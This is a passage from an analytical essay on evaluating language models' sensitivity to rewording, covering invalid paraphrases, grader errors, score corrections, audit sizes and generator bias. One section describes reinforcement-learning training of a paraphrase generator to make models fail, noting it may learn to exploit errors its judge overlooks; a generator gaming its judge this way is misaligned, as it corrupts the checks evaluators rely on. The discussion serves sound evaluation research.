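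Requiring a second judge to accept each paraphrase raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. Adding GPT-5 as that judge lowered the mismatch rate for 12 of the 15 models in this comparison, usually by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The rate fell by about half for GPT-4.1-mini and about a third for GPT-4.1, but by only a small fraction for weak models such as Qwen-3 0.6B, whose rate stayed near 18%.

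The size of the fall is surprising. Scattered invalid wordings should barely change the mismatch rate, because a few of them don't change a problem's most common verdict. Even if 7.6% of wordings were invalid, independent errors would make more than half of nine wordings invalid on only about one problem in 9,000. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate corresponds to 30 problems out of 970, and only about 19 remained after the stricter filtering (own calculations). So if invalid wordings caused these mismatches, the invalid wordings must have been concentrated in particular problems.

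The fall may also have happened because GPT-5 removed valid but unusual wordings, on which a model that is truly sensitive to wording would fail more often. GPT-5 removed about 13.5% of the rewordings that the first filter had accepted. If the 97.7% agreement applies to GPT-5, the annotators would have rejected only about four in ten of the removed wordings (own calculations). However, GPT-5.4-mini, the other second judge, removed nearly half of all the rewordings but lowered GPT-4.1's mismatch rate only to 2.67%. This suggests that removing unusual wordings is not enough to produce the larger fall, although a majority over fewer wordings is also noisier.

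Faghih and colleagues conclude that the instability persists under stricter filtering, and that their checks rule out invalid paraphrases as its cause. The conclusion is well supported for the weaker models. If Qwen-3 0.6B were otherwise stable, an invalid rate of 7.6% would lower its strict accuracy to about 32%, but it scored only 22.2%. The conclusion goes too far for the strongest models, because even at 97.7% agreement, the remaining 2.3% could make 16% of stable problems look fragile with 7.3 rewordings each (own calculations). We would therefore expect a large gap between any-wording and strict accuracy after refiltering whether or not a strong model is unstable.

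Memorisation is a rival explanation for the lower average, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and models may have seen the original wordings in training. Faghih and colleagues reply that answers flip in both directions. Of GPT-4.1's 30 mismatches, about 17 are problems where a correct answer to the original became wrong by majority, and 13 are problems where a wrong answer became right (own calculation). Memorising the originals doesn't explain those 13, but it could still account for much of the 4.3-point loss.

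Memorisation explains the strict score less convincingly. A model that knew only the original text of a problem should fail on most of its rewordings, but GPT-4.1 did this on fewer than 2% of the problems. On about 24%, it was right on most wordings and wrong on at least one (own calculation). Either a few bad wordings or real sensitivity to wording would produce that pattern. GPT-4.1 failed roughly 900 of the 8,200 rewordings (own calculation), so someone could largely settle which explanation is right by reading those 900.

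### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors widen the gap between strict accuracy and any-wording accuracy. A grader that rejects correct answers lowers strict accuracy, as invalid wordings do. If it accepts each correct answer with a probability of 0.98, an item that the model answers correctly in all ten wordings passes only 82% of the time. A grader that accepts wrong answers raises any-wording accuracy. If it accepts 2% of them, the model would appear to have latent knowledge on 18% of the items that it answers incorrectly in all ten wordings (own calculations).

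These calculations assume that grading errors are independent. But a grader that rejects "W (from wolfram)" will probably reject it every time, so its errors cluster on certain items or forms of answer.

A wording may also discourage the answer format that the grader needs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an extreme case on the ARC-Challenge science questions. One of its five prompt variants asked for step-by-step reasoning with the letter of the answer on the last line. The default grader looked mainly at the first character of the reply, but replies to this variant usually began with a word such as "Let" or "Looking". The measured accuracy of five small open-weight models fell by 72% to 88%, and four of them scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

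Two other ways of grading the same replies recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The first searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer" and recovered 93.8% of the loss on average. The second added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and made the model choose one of the four letters. It recovered 102.7%, which put accuracy slightly above that of the other prompts. The two methods differed most for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose accuracy rose from 10.4% to 71.0% with the search and to 89.6% with the forced choice. The search failed on some of Qwen's replies because the model had repeated letters until it ran out of space.

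If a strict score had included this variant with the original grader, it could have been at most 14.2% on average, even though the models averaged 79.6% on the other four (own calculation). Rewording a question can have a similar but milder effect. For example, a model may answer "I need the symbol for the element tungsten. What is it?" with a full sentence, but answer a shorter wording with a single letter. Researchers who store the complete replies can regrade them if they discover such a problem.

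Language-model graders accept more answer formats but make errors, and a majority vote among several graders doesn't remove them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compared the majority verdicts of panels of 5 to 17 model judges with reference labels. The panels were wrong on 19% of items from HaluEval, a test of spotting invented facts, and on 37% from LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions. On MMLU, a panel of 17 was wrong on 23% of items. Most of these tasks are harder than checking whether a reply says "W", so these error rates don't apply to grading short factual answers.

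Agreement among judges can also be misleading. On one item from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, every judge on the panel preferred the reply that the reference label marked as worse. The judges' confidence on this item was unusually sensitive to the order of the replies. Ba and colleagues combine this sensitivity with how undecided the panel is and how well each judge's confidence matches a prediction based on the other judges, which gives a risk score that needs no correct labels. Keeping only the half of MMLU items with the lowest risk reduced the panel's error rate from 23% to 6%. On LLMBar, the rate fell only to 24%, so the panel can still often be wrong on items with low risk scores.

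Researchers can also discard replies on which the graders disagree, but this changes which items they measure. For the two factual tests, Faghih and colleagues accepted a label only if at least three of four model judges agreed, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. They sampled 511 questions from TruthfulQA, but their results cover only 405 for GPT-4.1, 343 for Qwen-3 0.6B and 226 for Qwen-3 1.7B with reasoning. They don't report how much of this loss comes from disagreement. Some of it has other causes, because the GSM8K results, which don't depend on these judges, also cover fewer problems than were sampled.

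The missing questions are unlikely to be random. Judges tend to disagree about vague or partly correct answers, whose labels are also the most likely to change between wordings, so dropping these questions probably makes a model look more stable. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 58.5% is about 237 of 405 questions. Over all 511, it could be anywhere from 46% to 67%, depending on how many of the 106 missing questions would count as correct (own calculation). Comparisons between models are also less certain when each model is scored on a different set of questions.

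### Faults in the original item

A wrong answer in the key usually makes a model look consistently wrong on an item rather than sensitive to its wording. If the key said "Tu" for tungsten, a model that always answers "W" would fail every wording. Its P_C on that item would still be 1, and strict accuracy would lose that one item whether the test used five wordings or twenty.

However, if the original problem is ambiguous, like the one about Jenna and her four roommates, each rewording may resolve the ambiguity differently. A model can then look fragile even if it reasons correctly every time.

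In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 well-known benchmarks to several of the strongest models of January 2025 and read every question that at least one model failed. They treated the two faults separately, correcting wrong recorded answers and removing badly written questions. One removed question, from GSM8K, mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later.

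In their sample of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the recorded answer of only one, according to the paper's table of revisions. That makes 9% faulty, although the figure in the introduction is 5%. Most faults in GSM8K are therefore in the wording, which can make a model's answers appear fragile. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had mixed results on 26.5% of their problems. If 9% of all their problems were also faulty, faulty originals could account for up to 9 of those 26.5 percentage points (own calculation).

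Vendrow and colleagues also found that on most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions explained more than half of the models' failures. On most benchmarks, however, every model still made some real errors after the cleaning. They describe their count of faults as a lower bound because they didn't read questions on which every model agreed with the recorded answer. Some of those questions may be ambiguous, with all the models reading them the same way as the person who wrote the key.

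### Correcting the score

If a researcher knows the invalid rate, dividing average accuracy by 1 − ε estimates what it would have been with valid wordings only. This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Let A be the true average accuracy, q₁ the chance that a correct answer receives a mark, and q₀ the chance that a wrong answer receives none. The observed share of marks is

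p = A q₁ + (1 − A)(1 − q₀),

and solving for A gives

A = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction for model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the human-labelled sample used to estimate q₀ and q₁. For a grader with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, an observed accuracy of 80% becomes 82.4% (own calculation). If wrong answers never receive a mark and marks are wrongly lost only because of invalid wordings, then q₀ is 1, q₁ is 1 − ε, and A is p/(1 − ε).

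This version requires invalid wordings to be equally common among easy and hard items, and answers to them always to be marked wrong. Invalid wordings don't have to be independent, because clustering doesn't change an average. GPT-4.1's score of 89.7% shows what happens when the requirements aren't met. Dividing it by 0.95 gives 94.4%, close to the model's score on the original wordings. Dividing it by 0.924, the annotators' agreement rate, gives 97.1%, which is implausibly high (own calculations).

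The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is Youden's J, a measure of the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, and that using the same correction for two models can reverse their order. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, its J was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A shared correction for biology produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

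Dividing every model's score by the same 1 − ε can go wrong for a similar reason. Suppose 5% of the wordings are invalid. Model A answers 90% of the valid wordings correctly and gets no marks on the invalid ones, so it scores 85.5%. Model B answers 88% of the valid wordings correctly, but it has memorised many of the recorded answers and gets marks on 80% of the invalid ones, so it scores 87.6%. B still ranks above A after both scores are divided by 0.95 (own calculation). Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

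Strict accuracy is much harder to correct, so finding and removing the invalid wordings is safer than adjusting the score. Dividing the score by (1 − ε)^k requires invalid wordings to occur independently, and a small error in ε can change the result a lot. With ten wordings, an observed strict accuracy of 55% would become 75% if ε is 3% and 92% if ε is 5% (own calculation).

The easiest way to correct for invalid wordings is to have people read every wording that the model failed. A test of 1,000 items with ten wordings each has 10,000 wordings, but a model with 90% average accuracy fails only 1,000 of them. Once the readers have removed the invalid wordings, the remaining failures are real if the grader marked them correctly, which the same readers can also check.

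If reviewers check only the wordings a model failed on, invalid wordings stay in the test whenever the model happened to give the recorded answer. This usually matters little. If 5% of wordings are invalid and the model is marked correct on 30% of those, a true average accuracy of 90% is measured as 90.2% after the check (own calculation). Bias is a greater danger, since reviewers who know that a strong model failed may be quick to blame the question. Mixing in some wordings that the model answered correctly, without telling reviewers which are which, would reveal this bias. To compare models fairly, the team also has to remove a rejected wording from the results of every model, not only the one that failed on it.

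### How large an audit has to be

The models' answers can't replace an audit of the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues took the growing variety of answers as a good sign, but this variety can reveal only paraphrases that are too similar to the original, not ones that change the question's meaning.

A random sample of wordings, read by people, estimates ε directly. If a sample of n wordings contains no invalid ones, the 95% upper bound on ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for a perfect record of correct answers. Inserting this bound into (1 − ε)^k gives the largest share of stable items that could still look fragile:

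1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Wordings checked, none invalid | 95% upper bound on ε | Stable items that could look fragile, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

*Own calculation, assuming scattered invalid wordings that always cost a mark.*

An audit that finds no invalid wordings among 50 is therefore nearly useless for a strict score over ten wordings, although it would be acceptable for an average. To keep the last column below 5%, a clean audit has to cover about 58 times as many wordings as each perturbation set contains, or 584 for k = 10 and 1,168 for k = 20 (own calculation). Reading the failures takes less work than this for a strong model, but only the random sample gives an invalid rate that applies to all models, so the two checks complement each other.

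The sample should contain at most one wording per item. If invalid wordings cluster within items, ten wordings from one item provide much less information than ten from different items. It also makes sense to sample each kind of question separately. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, six of the 400 paraphrases (1.5%) were unfinished. All six came from GSM8K, one of the four test sets, so the overall rate understates the problem for GSM8K and overstates it for the other three.

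## How does the choice of generator bias the result?

Even if every wording is valid, the score estimates θ only for the kind of wordings that the generator writes. A model can look more stable when the generator favours plain, standard questions than when it favours convoluted ones. Filtering the wordings, searching for failures and selecting particular items can all bias the score further.

### Do models find model-written questions easier?

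Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase multiple-choice questions in three ways: by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, and without any rule. The table shows each model's average accuracy on six benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original | New words | New structure | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
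| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

*All values are percentages from Romanou and colleagues.*

Claude's accuracy hardly changed and GPT-5's fell by up to 5.66 points, while both Llama 3.1 models did better on all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest two reasons why paraphrases usually did little harm. Models may really cope better with free rewording than with typos and odd spacing. Or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier, either by standardising the language or because models prefer text that a model wrote. If the second explanation is right, the average understates the instability. For example, if unfamiliar phrasing lowers a model's accuracy by three points and tidier prose raises it by three, the measured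 accuracy doesn't change.

The Llama results seem to support the second explanation, but the same kinds of paraphrase lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 3.3 to 4.3 points when the prompt included worked examples. If the paraphrases were just easier to read, they should have helped in both cases. The answer format may be responsible. When the prompt included worked examples and had quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. A paraphrase could therefore change the model's score by a few points just by changing how often the model replies in the required format.

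GPT-5's 5.66-point loss is also hard to interpret. Adding spaces around punctuation, which changes no words, lowered its score by 3.7 points, and adding a persona to the prompt lowered it by 4.0. Perhaps only one or two of the 5.66 points come from the rewording itself.

*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that a model can make a question easier for itself. When GPT-4 rephrased and expanded each question before answering it, its average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. One task asked whether famous people were born in an even month, which GPT-4 sometimes took to mean a month with an even number of days. Its accuracy on this task rose from 58% to 84% when it restated the question first.

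These gains are much larger than we should expect from paraphrasing alone. The prompt encouraged GPT-4 to add detail, and the model could start working on the answer while writing out the longer question. This probably explains much of the gain on a task that asked for the last letters of four names. Accuracy on that task rose from 21% to 87%, although the original question was fairly clear. On the four tasks about ages, common sense, dates and sports, the average gain was only 3.5 points (own calculation).

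Later results are less favourable. Romanou and colleagues added an explanatory paraphrase to the prompt, which lowered accuracy for six of their eight main models. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write several paraphrases of each question in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, before answering it. Six models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. The share of attempted questions answered correctly rose for only three of the seven models (own calculation).

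Model-written wordings therefore sometimes make questions easier, most clearly when the original is ambiguous, but we can't assume they always do. We also can't tell whether they generally do from Srikanth and colleagues' comparison of human and machine-written paraphrases, because the two kinds also differed in how much they changed the original. A better experiment would have people write the rewordings, have a model tidy each one, and test other models on both versions.

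### Does a generator favour its own family?

A model may find questions easier when a related model wrote them, since the two probably learned from similar text. We can't detect this from one tested model, because one generator may simply write easier questions than another. We also can't detect it from one generator, because some models are simply stronger. We need at least two generators and two tested models. If a(M, G) is model M's accuracy on generator G's wordings, the family effect for families A and B is

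[a(A, A) − a(A, B)] − [a(B, A) − a(B, B)].

Suppose model A scores 85% on wordings from its own family and 82% on wordings from B's family, while model B scores 80% on wordings from A's family and 81% on wordings from its own. The family effect is then (85 − 82) − (80 − 81) = 4 points. The subtraction cancels out each model's general strength and the general difficulty of each generator's wordings.

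Existing results don't clearly show that a model scores differently on paraphrases from a generator in its own family. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, but GPT-5 lost more accuracy on GPT-4o's paraphrases than any other model in the main comparison by Romanou and colleagues. This suggests that sharing a family with the generator doesn't give a model a large advantage, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5 also lost accuracy under many other changes.

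*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used two generators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and tested both along with eight other models. Claude was the most consistent of the ten on both general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini came third on general knowledge and fourth on mathematics, although the paper's text puts it second. Claude's lead doesn't show a family effect, because the consistency score compares accuracy on the original, Gemini's version and Claude's version. If Claude found its own wordings easier than the other two, its accuracy would vary more between versions and its score would fall. The experiment includes the combinations needed for the formula above, but calculating the family effect requires separate accuracies on each generator's paraphrases, which the consistency score combines.

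*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on paraphrases from four generators. The table shows the model's results on PopQA, a large set of factual questions. A higher diversity score means that a generator's paraphrases of the same question differ more from each other.

| Generator | Diversity score | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
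| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.48 | 17.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 15.9% | 6.1% |
| Hallucination-R1 | 0.93 | 14.3% | 3.8% |

*Values from Yu and colleagues, who measured diversity on TruthfulQA.*

Qwen3-8B did best on its own wordings, then on those of an older Qwen model. However, it tends to write near-copies of the original, which are unlikely to change its answers much. Comparing wordings from Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 is fairer because their diversity scores are almost equal. Qwen3-8B scored 0.8 points higher on Qwen2.5-32B's wordings than on DeepSeek-V3's, and 0.6 points higher on another test, SimpleQuestions. The gap could be a small advantage from sharing a model family, or DeepSeek-V3's wordings could be slightly harder for every model. Testing a Llama or GPT model on the same wordings would help to tell these explanations apart.

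Yu and colleagues tested eight models from several companies in their main experiment, but both of their generators were based on Qwen2.5. A family effect could therefore have changed the ranking of the eight models, with no way to measure it. A study that compares models from different companies should report each generator's results separately, and it is safer still to use only generators unrelated to the tested models.

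### Do filters make the score a lower bound?

Most filters reject paraphrases that seem too far from the original. Some of the rejected paraphrases are valid but unusual, and models probably fail on them more often than on the ones the filters keep. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues claim that their figures are a lower bound on instability.

To see when the claim holds, suppose that the filters keep a share s of the valid wordings. The model fails on a share f_k of the valid wordings they keep and f_r of the valid wordings they reject. Its true failure rate on all valid wordings is s f_k + (1 − s) f_r. If a share ε of the kept wordings is invalid and the model always loses the mark on those, the measured failure rate is (1 − ε) f_k + ε. The measured rate is below the true one only if

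ε < (1 − s)(f_r − f_k) / (1 − f_k).

These examples assume that the filters keep 70% of valid wordings. For a strong model that fails on 5% of the kept wordings and 10% of the rejected ones, the claim is false if more than 1.6% of the kept wordings are invalid. For a weak model that fails on 30% of the kept wordings and 45% of the rejected ones, the limit is 6.4% (own calculations).

The invalid rate therefore matters. Annotators disagreed with the pipeline of Faghih and colleagues on 2.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 3.1% from SimpleQA, 5.4% from MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and 7.6% from GSM8K. If the annotated pairs had already passed the filters, these percentages are rough upper estimates of ε, because not all of the disputed pairs would make a model lose a mark.

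Below, we calculate how often models would have to fail on the rejected valid wordings for the claim to be true, assuming the filters rejected 30% of all valid wordings.

| Model and test | Assumed invalid rate | Failure rate on valid wordings kept | Needed failure rate on those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 2% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 5% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 5% | 39% | 49% |

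*Own calculation from the average accuracies in Faghih and colleagues.*

The requirements in the first and third rows are plausible. In the second, GPT-4.1 would have to fail almost four times as often on the rejected wordings as on the accepted ones. That seems unlikely unless the rejected wordings are very awkward, so the claim is doubtful for strong models on GSM8K.

The stricter filtering described in the previous section doesn't resolve this. We don't know whether GPT-5 removed mostly valid but unusual wordings, which would support the lower-bound claim, or mostly invalid ones, which would mean the original figures were too high.

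The pipeline's limit on lexical overlap probably has the opposite effect, because it removes near-copies of the original, on which models should seldom change their answer. Suppose that a fifth of the valid wordings are near-copies, and that a model fails on 2% of these and 6% of the rest. Removing the near-copies raises the failure rate from 5.2% to 6% (own calculation).

This matters if we want to estimate θ for real users, because many people ask simple questions in nearly the same words. A large share of users who want the symbol for tungsten probably type something very close to "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?" Others make typos or leave out words, which would lower θ. Users' wordings are plausibly harder for models overall than the filtered paraphrases, but the filters don't guarantee it.

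### Searching for wordings that cause failure

A search for wordings that make a model fail also finds broken wordings, as in the synonym-swapping attacks described earlier. If a share ε of the candidates is invalid and always causes failure, while valid candidates cause failure at a rate f, the invalid share of all failures is

ε / [ε + (1 − ε) f].

With ε at 2% and f at 3%, this is 0.02/0.0494, or about 40%. Only about 60% of the failures are therefore valid paraphrases, even though 98% of the candidates are.

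A filter helps, but it has to be very accurate. If it removes 90% of the invalid candidates and 10% of the valid ones, the share of failures that come from invalid candidates falls to 7%. If it removes only half of the invalid candidates and the same 10% of the valid ones, that share is still 27% (own calculations).

The more rewordings a search tries, the more likely it is to find an invalid one and count it as a model failure. If 2% of candidates are invalid and a search tries 100 per item, even a perfectly stable model will appear to fail on about 87% of items (own calculation). A report that a search "broke" a model on most questions is therefore weak evidence that the model is unstable until people have checked that the successful rewordings are valid.

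Yu and colleagues trained a generator to find such wordings. They started with Qwen2.5-3B and about 7,000 factual questions that another copy of this model had answered correctly. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. It had two stages:

1. The generator writes a group of paraphrases of one question. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each has the same meaning as the original, and any that fail this check earn nothing. The rest earn one point, plus up to one more for being different from the others in the group.
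2. Qwen2.5-3B then answers each paraphrase. A paraphrase now earns a reward only if it passes the meaning check and the answer no longer fully matches the recorded one. A completely wrong answer earns two extra points and a partial match earns one.

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, must reject a paraphrase that adds a condition, changes a number or relationship, or leaves out the main subject of the question. If it accepts an invalid paraphrase by mistake, the generator tends to earn a high reward, because such a paraphrase usually produces a wrong answer. The training therefore encourages the generator to make the kinds of error that the judge overlooks.

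Yu and colleagues checked for this with other judges and with people. On paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5%, Qwen3-235B 85.8% and Kimi-K2 83.7%. Graduate students checked a sample of 100 questions and accepted 83% by majority vote, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 89% (own calculation). The judge used in training was the most lenient of the four, as we would expect if the generator had learned to produce some paraphrases that this judge wrongly accepts, but the differences are small.

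How much these errors matter depends on the model tested. On TruthfulQA, a single accepted paraphrase made Llama 3.1 8B fail on 55% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5 failed on 6.2%, or 40 of 645 questions. If people would reject 17% of all the paraphrases, including everything DeepSeek-V3 rejected, about 5% of the accepted ones are invalid. That would be about 29 paraphrases for GPT-5 and 11 for Llama (own calculations). If each caused a failure, they would explain most of GPT-5's 40 failures but few of Llama's 136. The evidence of fragility is therefore strong for Llama and weak for GPT-5, though checking GPT-5's 40 failures by hand would take only an afternoon.

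When Yu and colleagues compare generators, they count a failure only if the judge accepts the paraphrase, but they divide by all the questions the model originally answered correctly. This lowers the failure rate of generators that write many invalid paraphrases. Dividing the failure rate by the share of paraphrases the judge accepts corrects for this, if that share is about the same for the questions the model originally got right as for the whole test.

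| Generator | Accepted by the judge | Published failure rate | Failure rate among accepted paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 38.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.2% | 41.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7% | 50.8% | 52% |
| Hallucination-R1 | 87.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

*Results for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. The first two columns of values are from Yu and colleagues and the last is an own calculation.*

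For this model, training mainly taught the small generator to write valid paraphrases. Its accepted paraphrases caused no more failures than those of DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Training had a larger effect when the tested model was Llama 3.1 8B, raising the corrected rate from 53% to 63% (own calculation).

All of the failure rates are high partly because the generators' instructions suggested confusing wording, such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which would make a question harder for people as well. Yu and colleagues argue that long or complex sentences don't fully explain the failures, because the paraphrases that caused failures were about as long and complex as those that didn't. But both groups of paraphrases were deliberately difficult, and the comparison doesn't show how people would have done on them, so we can't tell how much of the failure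 rate is specific to language models.

One of the paper's examples suggests that some models misinterpret the question rather than fail to retrieve the fact. The correct answer was "Greek", but the model answered "English" after one paraphrase and "film" after another. If it had only failed to retrieve the right language, it would more likely have named a wrong language both times.

### Choosing items on which a model wavers

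The choice of items can bias a score even if the wordings are perfect. Choi built RoParQ from multiple-choice questions in four existing test sets. Each question had three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini and one by Claude. Llama 3.1 8B, acting as the judge model, answered each version eight times with the options in different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly all eight times on one or two of the three versions.

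This kept about a third of the questions, from 16% of ARC's to 39% of MathQA's (own calculations). An earlier step had removed all questions under ten words, including any as short as the one about tungsten. The scores describe questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers inconsistently, so we can't use them to estimate how often models answer ordinary questions inconsistently.

Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, Choi calculates the model's accuracy on each of the three versions and takes the standard deviation of these values. XParaCon is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over all questions, so it rises by 1 when that average halves.

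On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.186, which corresponds to an average spread of 0.22. The selection kept 24% of these questions. If the other 76% had no spread, the average over all the questions would be 0.05, for a score of about 4.2 (own calculations). The true score over all the questions is probably between 2.186 and 4.2, since Llama could also be inconsistent on questions where it never had a perfect record.

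The selection is particularly unfair to the judge model, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had the lowest consistency of the ten models on both parts of the test, lower even than Mistral 7B, which was much less accurate. This may be partly because the test contains only questions on which Llama was inconsistent, whether or not the other models were.

Some of the selected questions may not be sensitive to wording. Suppose Llama has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each of the 24 attempts, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent. It would then have a perfect record on any one version 66% of the time, and the question would have a 67% chance of being selected (own calculation). An error caused by an unlucky order of the options could be mistaken for an effect of the paraphrase.

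This also affects the paper's experiment on making models more consistent. Choi trained three models to restate each question and check that their answer stayed the same. On general knowledge, the average spread fell by 26% for Llama, 12% for Mistral 7B and 5% for Qwen3-4B (own calculations). Llama may have improved most because it had the most to learn, but the way the questions were selected would produce the same pattern. They were chosen because Llama had been inconsistent on them, so any change to its behaviour, even a useless one, would tend to make it more consistent on them. A fairer test would choose the questions with one set of paraphrases and measure consistency with another.

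The training and test questions also came from the same two generators, Gemini and Claude, so the models might have learned those generators' style instead of becoming more robust in general. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training Qwen3-8B on their generator's paraphrases and testing it on wordings from three other generators as well. Its strict accuracy on PopQA rose by 4.3 points on the training generator's wordings and by 3.3 to 4.5 points on the others, so the improvement wasn't limited to one generator's style.

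RoParQ may also be biased because Choi showed the generators the correct answer along with the question. This may help them keep the meaning, but it could also lead them to include a hint, such as "wolfram" in a question whose answer is W. Hints would make the new versions easier than the original. It is safer to show the answer only to the judge that checks validity.

### Human, rule-based, model-written and user wordings

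| Source of wordings | Main advantage | Likely bias compared with users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to paraphrase | Varied vocabulary and structure | Too close to the original, because the writers have just read it |
| Fixed rules, such as adding typos | Anyone can repeat them exactly | Either direction, depending on how many changes the researcher makes |
| Language models | Cheap and fluent | Usually too tidy, unless told to be confusing |
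| Questions collected from users | The right population for a claim about use | Depends on which users and questions enter the collection |

*Own assessment.*

When rules generate the variants, the researchers' settings can strongly affect the result. By default, the typo generator of Romanou and colleagues gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for changes, which probably produces far more typos than most users would make. Typos lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.3 points on average and that of Qwen 3 32B by 7.5, much more than paraphrasing did, but this doesn't show that typos matter more than phrasing in practice. When the team varied the number of typos on two large open-weight models, accuracy mostly fell as the number rose, so a lighter setting would have produced a smaller loss.

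People who paraphrase a question usually see it first, so they are likely to reuse some of its words. A researcher could avoid this by giving writers a situation instead of the question. For the tungsten item, the instruction might read "You are labelling a box of metal samples and need the short form for this one", next to a picture of a tungsten sample with its name. The writers would then write their own questions. Some would ask for something slightly different, so these wordings would need more checking than ordinary paraphrases.

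Questions from real users are the most relevant but also the hardest to use, because someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Grouping them by embedding similarity, the obvious method, would leave out the most unusual phrasings, just as a similarity filter does. People could instead match the questions by the answer each user was looking for, which is slower but doesn't depend on similar wording. Common questions would also have thousands of versions and rare ones only a few, so the items with enough wordings to estimate θ would mostly be about popular topics.

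A study can combine several of these sources, for example by generating most wordings with models from two or three companies and collecting human or user wordings for a random sample of items. If a model's θ averages 0.95 on the generated wordings and 0.90 on the human ones for the same items, the generated wordings make the model look more stable than it is for people. The study could report both averages, or subtract the 0.05 difference from the average for the remaining items. This adjustment wouldn't be reliable for any single item, because a human phrasing that makes one question harder may make another easier.
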